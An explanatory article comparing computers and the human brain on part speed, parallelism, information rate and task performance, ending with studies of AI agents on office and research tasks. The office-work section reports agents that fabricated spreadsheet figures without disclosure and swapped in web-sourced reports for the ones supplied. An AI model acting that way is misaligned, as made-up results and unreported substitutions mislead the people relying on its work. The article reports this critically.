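# Computers and the human brain compared: speed, complexity and what follows for machine intelligence

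## Neurons, transistors and the units used to compare them

Comparisons between computers and the human brain use common scales for how fast their parts work, how many parts they have, how those parts connect, and how much computing each does in a second. Mathematicians and engineers began making such comparisons in the 1940s, while building the first electronic computers. Since the 1990s, forecasters have also used them to estimate when machines will match human intelligence, usually by working out how much computing the brain does and then predicting when a machine will match it.

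### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Signals reach it mostly on short branches, the dendrites, and leave along a longer fibre, the axon. Each incoming signal slightly shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane, toward a threshold if the signal is excitatory and away from it if the signal is inhibitory. These shifts spread to the base of the axon and add up there. The neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down the axon only when the total reaches the threshold.

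Sources differ on how many inputs enter the sum. Hutchins, Aune and Jessop, in *Information Processing Within Neurons*, give 10,000 per neuron, while the neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), gives an average of around 1,000 for mammals. The inputs also carry different weight, because the voltage shifts fade as they spread and an input at the far tip of a dendrite therefore has less influence, according to the textbook section *The postsynaptic neuron sums excitatory and inhibitory input*. A neuron's spikes all have roughly the same size and shape, and the information lies in their timing and in the firing rate, the number of spikes per second, measured in hertz. Some neurons, including most of those in the retina, do not spike at all and send signals that vary continuously in strength.

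A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse* (Ramírez-Expósito, Cueto-Ureña and Martínez-Martos, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When a spike reaches the end of the axon, calcium flows in and causes tiny sacs of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, to fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release their contents. The neurotransmitter then binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which convert the chemical signal back into a change in voltage. Thousands of different proteins take part, and the signal changes as it crosses the synapse.

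Learning changes how strongly one neuron affects the next. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the synapse between two neurons strengthens when both are repeatedly active at the same time. *Computational analysis of learning in young and ageing brains* calls this principle the foundation for later work. Experimenters found such an effect in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, where synapses stayed stronger after a rapid burst of stimulation to the incoming fibres. According to *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity*, one major mechanism is that the receiving cell moves receptors into its membrane at the synapse to strengthen it, or takes them out to weaken it.

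Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories by changing its synapses, but some disagree. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* lists findings that are hard to reconcile with this view. Two neurons must fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change a synapse, yet animals learn to connect events that are hours apart. Most of the small outgrowths that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, but memories can last far longer. Synapses may still store information, but these findings leave open whether something else in the cell does too. If so, a count of synapses would understate how much the brain can store.

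An AI model consists largely of parameters, which are stored numbers that training adjusts. People often compare these to synapses, as Mordecki (2026) notes in *Hostages*. Both set how strongly one unit affects another, but a parameter is a single number, while a synapse is a small chemical system whose behavior depends on its past activity.

### Transistors, chips and packages

Digital chips are built from transistors, which are electronic switches. A transistor has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them controls whether current flows between the other two. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate. An "and" gate, for instance, outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Engineers combine gates into circuits that add, multiply, compare and store numbers.

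These circuits work in step with a clock, a regular electrical pulse. A clock cycle is the time between pulses, and it has to be long enough for every signal to settle before the next step begins. At three billion pulses per second, a cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond. A processor core is a unit that fetches instructions and carries them out. Simple processors have one core, and the graphics processors on which most AI models run have thousands of much simpler arithmetic units working in parallel. Memory holds the program and its data. A small amount of fast memory sits next to the cores, and a much larger, slower memory is further away, often on separate chips.

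Here, "chip" means a die, which is one piece of processed silicon. Manufacturers print many dies on a round silicon wafer and then cut them apart. A package joins several dies and their memory in one component, which the manufacturer sells as one processor. To make a wafer-scale chip, manufacturers leave most of the wafer in one piece and use it as a single processor. Someone who says that "one chip" rivals the brain could mean any of these, and they contain vastly different amounts of silicon.

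### Measures of speed

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one operation is typically an addition or multiplication of two such numbers. FLOP without the "/s" normally means a total, such as all the arithmetic used to train a model. A chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 64-bit numbers, so two FLOP/s figures are comparable only if the number formats match.

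Older work uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made some of the best-known forecasts of the 1990s, used this unit. An instruction is a single command to the processor, such as "fetch this number" or "jump to that line". Many instructions do no arithmetic, while others do several multiplications at once, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s.

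Both units measure throughput, the amount of work completed per second, however much of it is done in parallel. They don't measure latency, the time one result takes from start to finish. Suppose a bakery has a large oven that bakes 60 loaves in 40 minutes and a small one that bakes a single loaf in 20 minutes. The small oven has half the latency, but the large one has thirty times the throughput, at 90 loaves an hour against 3. Buying ten more large ovens would raise throughput further but wouldn't shorten the wait for one loaf.

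Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read stored data, often determines how fast a program runs. A hypothetical processor that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but read only 10¹² bytes per second would have to perform a thousand operations on each byte to reach its peak speed. A program that performs only two operations per byte would run at 0.2% of that peak. This percentage is the program's utilisation, which advertised FLOP/s figures do not include.

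### Two designs

Most computers have to read from memory because they keep it separate from the processor. Memory holds the program and the data, and the processor fetches what it needs, works on it, and writes the result back. This arrangement is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in a 1945 report on a planned machine, the EDVAC. An article in Communications of the ACM calls that report the symbolic founding text of computer architecture, but adds that early builders relied more directly on lectures and reports from 1946.

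The brain has no such division. On the standard view, the synapses that pass signals along also store what the brain has learned. The neurons also all work at the same time. Luo's example in Nautilus is a tennis player returning a serve. Light from the ball activates many cells in the retina at once, and by the time their signals have crossed two or three synapses, parallel circuits have extracted the ball's position, direction and speed.

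Computers and brains differ less in parallelism than they did when the first computers were built. Chips now have many cores, and AI models were designed for hardware that does thousands of multiplications at once. The separation of memory from processing has been harder to remove, which is why memory bandwidth matters so much.

### Von Neumann's comparison

Von Neumann also made the classic early comparison between the two designs. He was due to give Yale's Silliman Lectures on the subject in spring 1956. According to the University of St Andrews' *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, he was too ill to give them, and his unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death.

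The mathematician's method, as von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, applied it, was to treat the neuron as a switching part and set it beside the vacuum tubes and early transistors of his day. A neuron that fires only when two inputs arrive together behaves as an "and" gate, and one that fires on either input behaves as an "or" gate. He then compared the parts on speed, size, energy and precision:

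| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or transistor | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time before the part can act again | about 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | machine, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per part | about 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | brain, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | about 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | brain, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Precision of a number | 2 to 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits | machine |

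He divided the brain's advantage in size by its disadvantage in speed and concluded that a given volume of neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as the same volume of electronics. He also expected brains to be highly parallel, because small, slow, cheap parts favour a machine that does many things at once, and computers to be mostly serial, because large, fast, costly parts favour working in sequence.

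Von Neumann's figure of 10,000 assumes that serial and parallel work are interchangeable, but he pointed out that they are not. Some serial procedures cannot be made parallel, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. A machine that does parallel work serially needs more memory to store the intermediate results. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a summary of his views, credits him with the stronger conclusion that brains solve problems faster than computers because they are parallel. The 1958 comparison covers parts and actions, and does not measure how long a brain or a computer takes to complete a task.

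The book's most original argument concerns precision. In a long calculation, early errors grow with later steps, which is why computers carried 10 or 12 digits even when nobody needed an answer that exact. Neurons send quantities as firing rates, which are accurate to 2 or 3 digits at best. Von Neumann inferred that the brain must use few steps in sequence, because errors would make the result of a long chain of arithmetic useless. He cited the retina, which reorganises an image in three successive synapses. The brain gains reliability in exchange for lower precision, since losing one spike barely alters a firing rate, whereas losing one digit can make a stored number meaningless.

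Parallel wiring can also recover some precision. If *n* neurons carry the same quantity and each has an independent error of size σ, the error of their average is σ/√*n*. With Luo's figures of 100 neurons feeding the same target, each with an error of 1 in 100, the error of the average is 0.01/√100, or 1 in 1,000. The gain shrinks if the neurons tend to err in the same direction.

Parts of von Neumann's comparison are now out of date. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland remarked in a foreword to a later edition of his book that microchips had eliminated the neuron's size advantage, at least on a flat surface. Von Neumann's estimate of the brain's memory, 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, assumed that nobody truly forgets anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected in another foreword that people retain only a very small fraction of their experience. Von Neumann stressed that no known computer could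 work reliably with only 2 or 3 decimal digits of precision, but AI models now often run on 8-bit numbers, which have about that precision.

The Churchlands read the book as showing that the brain is a parallel *analog* machine, one that works with continuously varying quantities. *Von Neumann on the brain* replies that this overstates von Neumann's position, and the text supports that reply. He thought the nervous system was probably mostly digital, with some analog processes mixed in, but he warned that these complications make a neuron more than one switch. He thought that if the synapse is the right thing to count, there are 10 to 100 times as many working parts.

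### Five different questions

Someone who asks whether computers are "faster than the brain" may have any of several questions in mind, and each needs its own measurement.

- Which has the faster parts? This takes the time a neuron and a transistor each need before they can act again.
- Which finishes a task sooner? This takes a stopwatch and a task that both can do. The answer depends on how many steps have to follow one another as well as on the speed of each step.
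- Which has more parts? This is a matter of counting, once it is settled whether a neuron, a synapse or something smaller corresponds to a transistor.
- Which does more operations per second? This is roughly the number of parts times their rate, but somebody first has to define an "operation" for living tissue.
- Which is more capable? This takes a set of tasks and a way to mark the results. The program, or the wiring, matters here as much as the hardware.

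In the 1950s, the comparison already depended on the unit used. By von Neumann's count, a computer of that time had about 10⁴ switching parts, which together could switch at most 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times per second. He put the brain at 10¹⁰ neurons, each able to fire about 70 times a second, for a total of roughly 7 × 10¹¹ spikes per second. The machine's parts were up to 100,000 times faster, but the brain had a million times more of them, so its total was about 7 to 70 times higher. The computer could not recognise a face, but it could still multiply two ten-digit numbers before a person had finished writing them down.

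## How fast the parts run, and why the ratio does not carry over to thinking

In von Neumann's table, the machine's parts were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons. Transistors have become much faster since then, so the same comparison now gives a ratio in the millions. That ratio applies only to single parts, and it is a poor guide to how long a brain or a computer takes to think something through.

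### Firing rates and the energy budget

In his Nautilus article, Luo puts the highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes per second and the fastest transmission across a chemical synapse at about one millisecond. By either measure, a neuron can perform at most about a thousand basic steps per second. Electrical synapses, which use no neurotransmitter, can in principle be faster, and so can events within a single dendrite.

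Most neurons fire far below this limit. Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that strong stimuli can drive the cells that carry signals out of the eye at an average of 50 Hz, but that neurons in the mammalian cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average only a few spikes per second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives firing rates of 0.15 to 16 Hz, with means of 1.5 to 4 Hz.

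A much higher average firing rate would use too much energy. After each spike, a neuron has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane using ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The same paper gives rodent figures of about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per second for a neuron's whole energy budget and about 1.2 × 10⁸ for one spike. At 4 Hz, spikes use about a fifth of the budget. At 100 Hz, spikes alone would use more than five times the budget. A few neurons can fire quickly for a short time, but the cortex doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so.

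These energy budgets do not measure the firing rate. The best-known one, which David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up for rat cortex in 2001, assumed a mean rate of 4 Hz, according to the review *Synapses*. Peter Lennie's 2003 analysis is more useful here because it calculates a limit on how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support. According to *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*, Lennie estimated that a spike uses about 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. At that rate of energy use, a neuron on the rodent budget could fire less than one spike per second.

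Later work revised the early energy estimates in both directions. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that spikes use much less energy than those estimates implied, because the sodium that enters during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the early estimates were too low for synapses because they assumed too little neurotransmitter release. The exact average firing rate is therefore uncertain. For the cortex, a range from a fraction of a spike to a few spikes per second seems safe, while an average of 100 seems too high.

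### Fibres, wires and clocks

Signals also need time to travel. The thinnest nerve fibres carry spikes at about 1 metre per second, and the thickest, which are insulated with fatty myelin, at about 100. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. *Evolution of the human brain* puts the total length of the brain's connections at more than 100,000 kilometres and argues that wiring and processing time limit what a brain can do.

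Larger brains should be slower for this reason, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reports that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while the frequencies of their main electrical rhythms stayed much the same. One proposed explanation is that a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the extra distance.

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and electrical signals in a good cable are about as fast. Resistance makes electrical signals slower in the very thin wires inside a chip. The table lists these speeds alongside the clock rates of current processors.

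| | Brain | Computer | Computer's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest rate of one part | about 1,000 spikes per second | 2 to 6 billion clock cycles per second | 2 to 6 million |
| Average rate in the cortex, against the clock | about 4 spikes per second or fewer | 2 to 6 billion clock cycles per second | 500 million or more |
| Time to pass a signal to the next part | about 10⁻³ seconds (fastest chemical synapse) | about 10⁻¹¹ seconds (logic gate) | about 100 million |
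| Signal speed over a distance | 1 to 100 metres per second | about 2 × 10⁸ metres per second | 2 million to 200 million |

"A million times faster" is therefore a low estimate, although the row for average rates overstates the computer's advantage, because most of a chip's transistors do not switch in any given cycle. Luo's own ratio is 10 million, which he gets by dividing a personal computer's 10 billion arithmetic operations per second by a neuron's thousand steps per second. This mixes throughput with latency, since a processor reaches 10 billion partly by doing several operations at once.

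Distance also delays signals in large computers. Light in a fibre travels less than 7 centimetres in one cycle of a 3 GHz clock, so a signal takes about 1,500 cycles to cross a 100-metre data centre.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, had a 100 kHz clock in the 1940s. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at 4.77 MHz, and by 2002 Intel was selling a 3 GHz processor, over 600 times faster. By 2024 the highest clock rate of any processor on sale had only doubled, to 6.2 GHz, which that processor reaches only in short boosts. Enthusiasts using extreme cooling reached 9.12 GHz in 2025.

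Heat is the reason. The power that a switching circuit uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given amount), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k*. The capacitance falls by *k*, and for decades they could also lower the voltage by *k* and raise the clock rate by *k*. Power per transistor then falls by *k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip gets no hotter. This pattern is known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

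Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At very low voltages a transistor does not switch off completely, and current leaks through it all the time. If the voltage stays fixed while transistor dimensions shrink and the clock rate rises by a factor of *k*, each transistor uses as much power as before, so heat per unit of area rises by *k*². For a typical generation, *k* is around 1.4, which doubles the heat from the same area of silicon. Manufacturers instead kept clock rates nearly flat and used the additional transistors for more cores.

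The speed ratio between a neuron and a clocked circuit has barely changed in two decades. Computers have become far more powerful in that time mainly by doing more things at once.

### The hundred-step argument

The ratio would carry over to thinking in one case. If somebody built a copy of a brain with the same wiring, and made every neuron, synapse and fibre a million times faster, it would have the same thoughts in a millionth of the time. Ordinary computers are not copies of this kind. They run other procedures, with a different number of steps, and the time that a procedure takes is

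time = number of steps in sequence × time per step

A computer whose steps are a million times shorter than the brain's is no faster overall if its program needs a million times as many steps in a row.

In 1982, Feldman and Ballard, two computer scientists at the University of Rochester, estimated how many sequential steps the brain can take to recognise an object. Cognitive scientists at the time modelled thinking almost entirely on conventional serial computers. A person can recognise an object in about half a second, and a neuron needs roughly 5 milliseconds to take in signals and respond, which leaves time for about 100 steps in sequence (0.5 / 0.005). It is hard to imagine a serial program recognising a chair in 100 instructions, so the brain must do an enormous amount of work in parallel at each step. Feldman later called this the "100-step program" constraint.

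The real allowance is probably smaller, because cells in the retina need tens of milliseconds to turn light into a neural signal, and if the person has to press a button, the muscles need time as well. Luo's tennis player returns the serve within a few hundred milliseconds, including the time to move. Low firing rates restrict the allowance further. A cortical neuron that averages 4 Hz fires about twice in half a second, which is too few spikes to determine a precise firing rate. The brain presumably relies on many neurons carrying the same quantity, as in the earlier averaging example.

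Serial processing remains implausible even if a neural step takes one millisecond instead of 5, because that would still allow only 500 steps. Some dendritic events may be faster still. A neuron that combines a thousand inputs also does more in one step than a processor does in one simple instruction, but combining them at once is itself parallel work, which supports Feldman and Ballard's argument.

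The argument concerns only things that people do quickly. Someone who spends an hour on a proof has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, so the argument does not rule out a long chain of reasoning. In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland (2022) limit the claim to *some* complex tasks, which large, dense networks of simple units can solve in a modest number of sequential steps.

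### The least time a language model needs per token

Language models belong to the same family of networks. They write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, finishing each token before starting the next. To produce a token, the model runs a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025, has 61 layers. Each layer has several stages, so one token takes a few hundred stages in sequence, not far from the number Feldman and Ballard allowed for a brain.

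If each stage took a single clock cycle, the model would produce a token in well under a microsecond. It takes thousands of times longer, mostly because the processor has to read the parameters from memory. For a single user the lower limit is

least time per token = active parameters × bytes per parameter / memory bandwidth

"Active" parameters are those that the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, but it consists partly of many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them at a time, so about 37 billion are active. Each takes one byte. Nvidia's B200, a two-die package, reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. The least time is then

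37 × 10⁹ bytes / (8 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 4.6 milliseconds

or about 216 tokens per second. This is close to the 5 milliseconds that Feldman and Ballard's argument allows for one step of one neuron. The package goes through about nine million clock cycles in that time and spends nearly all of them waiting. Its arithmetic units could do the two operations that each parameter needs, about 74 billion in total, in less than 20 microseconds.

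The whole model does not fit into one B200, so an operator might spread it over eight. If all eight read equal shares at once, the minimum time per token falls to about 0.6 milliseconds, or roughly 1,700 tokens per second. Actual speeds are lower because the packages have to exchange results many times per token and read a cache of intermediate results for all the preceding text. This cache grows as the conversation does.

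Operators usually work around this limit by serving many users together, so that one reading of a parameter contributes to many answers. This greatly raises throughput, but no user's answer arrives sooner. Speculative decoding can speed up individual answers. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which can yield several tokens for one reading of the parameters. This works best where the text is easy to predict. Processors with more memory bandwidth also help, although memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

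### Ten bits per second

The hundred-step argument explains how people can be quick even though their neurons are slow. But in a January 2025 essay in the journal Neuron, Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, which they point out is slow given how many neurons people have.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits pick out one possibility among 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. To estimate a rate, Zheng and Meister ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time and count only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second, at about 5 characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

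2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The force of a keystroke does not count, because it does not change the text. Typists also depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they type random letters.

Meister told The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that he and Zheng had checked whether slow fingers explain the low rate, and found that people take information in no faster. Their best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. That is 65 / 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second, in a task that hardly requires fast hands. The rate does not change much when people have to remember the information for longer. A champion who memorised a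 shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds and recalled it after five minutes took in about 18 bits per second.

"About 10" is a loose summary of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected, which run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Reading comes out at 28 to 45. Listening to English is put at 13 bits per second and speaking, measured across 17 languages, at 39. Much of that gap probably comes from how far each method accounts for the predictability of words. A tenfold spread would be a serious problem for most measurements, but it matters little for the contrast that Zheng and Meister want to draw.

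They contrast this rate with what the senses take in. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People therefore use roughly one bit in 100 million. That ratio depends on where one measures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of only about 10⁷ bits per second for the human retina's entire output, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. By that estimate, people use about one bit in a million, which still needs explaining.

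Slow neurons don't explain why a whole person transmits only around 10 bits per second. A spike carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical neuron that fires a few times per second can match that rate. Zheng and Meister also reject noise as an explanation, since one fibre of the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond. They attribute much of the gap to a change from parallel to serial processing. The retina and visual cortex process the whole scene at once, but people follow one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister leave open why deliberate thought should be serial in an organ with so many parallel parts.

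The same way of counting also applies to the language model above. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, 216 tokens per second is about 800 bits per second, and the ideal limit for eight packages is about 6,500. The model is then somewhere between 80 and 650 times as fast as the typist. That ratio is large, but thousands of times smaller than the ratio between a clock cycle and a spike.

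The main published objection concerns movement. According to Xie and Alanwar, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in a Comment that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of the body. They said this control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, calling the argument there "pretty airtight".

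It is hard to say how far above 10 bits per second the rate for controlling the body is. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, sampled 10 times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. This treats every joint as independent of the others and every sample as independent of the one before. Neither is true of a walking person, so the real figure for the same coarse description must be lower. Even so, the body's control system probably handles far more than 10 bits per second. In comparisons with machines, the figure of 10 bits per second is best applied to deliberate, step-by-step tasks such as typing, and should not be used for a robot that has to catch its balance.

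Zheng and Meister answer a different version of the objection, that people absorb a great deal from their surroundings without noticing. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. Narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to about 40 conveys log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that one well-studied kind of unconscious learning takes in very little information. It doesn't address Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point, which is about moment-to-moment control rather than what the brain stores.

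Jiang accepts the estimate but thinks it describes only the slowest layer of behaviour. It counts a skilled cube solver's few decisions per second about which face to turn, but leaves out how the spinal cord, the muscles and the feel of the cube guide each turn. He also notes that every existing figure comes from people acting through an ordinary body, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in the figures. Zheng and Meister predict that no such stream exists, and that somebody with a high-bandwidth brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. The implants they cite cannot show whether they are right, because the fastest decoded speech at 62 words per minute, about half the speed of the typist.

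## How much faster computers are on tasks both can do

A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers with pen and paper needs about eight minutes, or roughly 500 seconds. The method taught in school takes 100 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions, which works out at two or three seconds each. A current processor core multiplies the same numbers in about three clock cycles, or one nanosecond at 3 GHz. The ratio is

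500 seconds / 10⁻⁹ seconds = 5 × 10¹¹

so the processor is about 500 billion times faster.

The processor multiplies about 500 billion times faster than a person, although its clock cycle is only a few million times shorter than the interval between a neuron's fastest firings. In 500 seconds, a person has time for 100,000 neural steps in sequence, each lasting 5 milliseconds. The processor needs three steps of a third of a nanosecond each, so its steps are 15 million times shorter and it takes about 33,000 times fewer of them. It needs so few because it has a circuit built only for multiplication, while a person has to recall times tables, write down digits and keep the columns straight.

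A language model that writes out the steps loses most of this advantage. At the 4.6 milliseconds per token calculated earlier, writing 300 tokens would take about 1.4 seconds, and the model might still get a digit wrong. That is about 360 times faster than the person, but over a billion times slower than one multiplication on the chip that runs the model. Models can avoid the problem by calling a calculator program.

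### Office work

Most paid work is less well defined than multiplication, and no chip has a circuit for it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed people and AI agents on 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. An AI agent is a language model that operates a computer by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired 48 freelancers, three for each task. Four agents did the same tasks, and a program marked the results at several checkpoints.

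On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

The agents were fast partly because they wrote programs for nearly everything, even design, while the freelancers clicked through spreadsheets and slide software. Writing programs worked badly when a task required the agents to see. One such task, which Wang and colleagues call trivial for a person, was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the bills made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying it had done so. Another agent could not read the company reports it had been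 given, so it searched the web for other versions and used those.

Comparing only the tasks that both completed keeps an agent that gives up after a minute from looking very fast. The restriction barely mattered in this study, since the agents took 88.6% less time across all tasks. But the figure of 8.5 measures only how much faster the agent is when it succeeds. Somebody who hands over a task does not know in advance whether the agent will succeed, and made-up numbers in a spreadsheet can waste more time than the agent saved.

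Comparing only tasks that both can do also favours tasks that suit the machine, and the set of such tasks changes as models improve. Suppose an agent can do only one of two tasks, and does it 20 times as fast as a person. A better model does that task 25 times as fast and can also do the other, but only 3 times as fast. The average ratio falls from 20 to 14, although the new model is better at both tasks. Changes in the average ratio over time are therefore hard to interpret unless the tasks stay the same.

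None of the 16 tasks involved moving anything. People are often still faster at physical work, because motors and grip limit a robot's speed as much as computing does. A robot's processor may choose the next movement within milliseconds, but the arm still has to speed up, slow down and avoid damaging what it holds. Robots that fold laundry have generally taken longer over a shirt than a practised person does, and a faster chip alone would not make them as fast.

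### Research problems with a time limit

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in AI research engineering. The problems are open-ended, and the score keeps rising as the solution improves. METR designed them so that most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

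With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution much faster than a person, but they gained less from extra time. A person may spend much of the first two hours understanding the code, which helps them make progress later.

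RE-Bench does not give a single speed ratio. Agents were faster at reaching the scores they achieved within two hours. Where only the experts reached a score, there is no agent time to compare, so a list of "tasks both can do" would leave that score out.

The agents in that comparison ran on 2024 models. METR has since included the RE-Bench problems in a larger set of software tasks, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in that set. Human experts would therefore probably now need well over eight hours to overtake the best agents.

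### Task length in human time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. People often mistake it for a measure of speed. METR pays experts to do each task and averages their successful times. It then runs a model on every task several times, fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

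METR does not publish exact times for the models themselves, because these times vary greatly with the company running the model and the software around it, but it reports that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on tasks they complete. It says this is because agents often write code in one go, look up fewer things and produce code faster. This fits the figure of 8.5 from office work, though both cover only successes. A task that takes a person 12 hours might take such an agent two or three.

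Recent horizons are long but imprecisely measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the task set, which has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those take humans. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

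The 50% threshold is low for most practical purposes. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it does not show reliable performance at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at about 4 hours for 80% success. That is still long, but a manager who needs the work to be right four times out of five should use 4 hours, not 16.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

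METR's human times have two opposing biases. METR counts only successful human attempts, so its times are too short for tasks that many experts fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR's experts also start each task unfamiliar with the project, and METR thinks its times probably overstate what a professional would need in an everyday job. Naam reports estimates that somebody who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. If so, the lack of context matters much more than the missing failures, and the horizons are too long as a guide to ordinary work.

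Figures from inside AI companies support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Succeeding on fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of a 16-hour horizon, though OpenAI's tasks and marking differ from METR's.

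Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. He thinks agents do better on benchmarks because benchmarks need tasks a program can mark, which favours tidy ones. METR largely accepts this, and found in follow-up work that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result rather than just whether it passes automatic tests.

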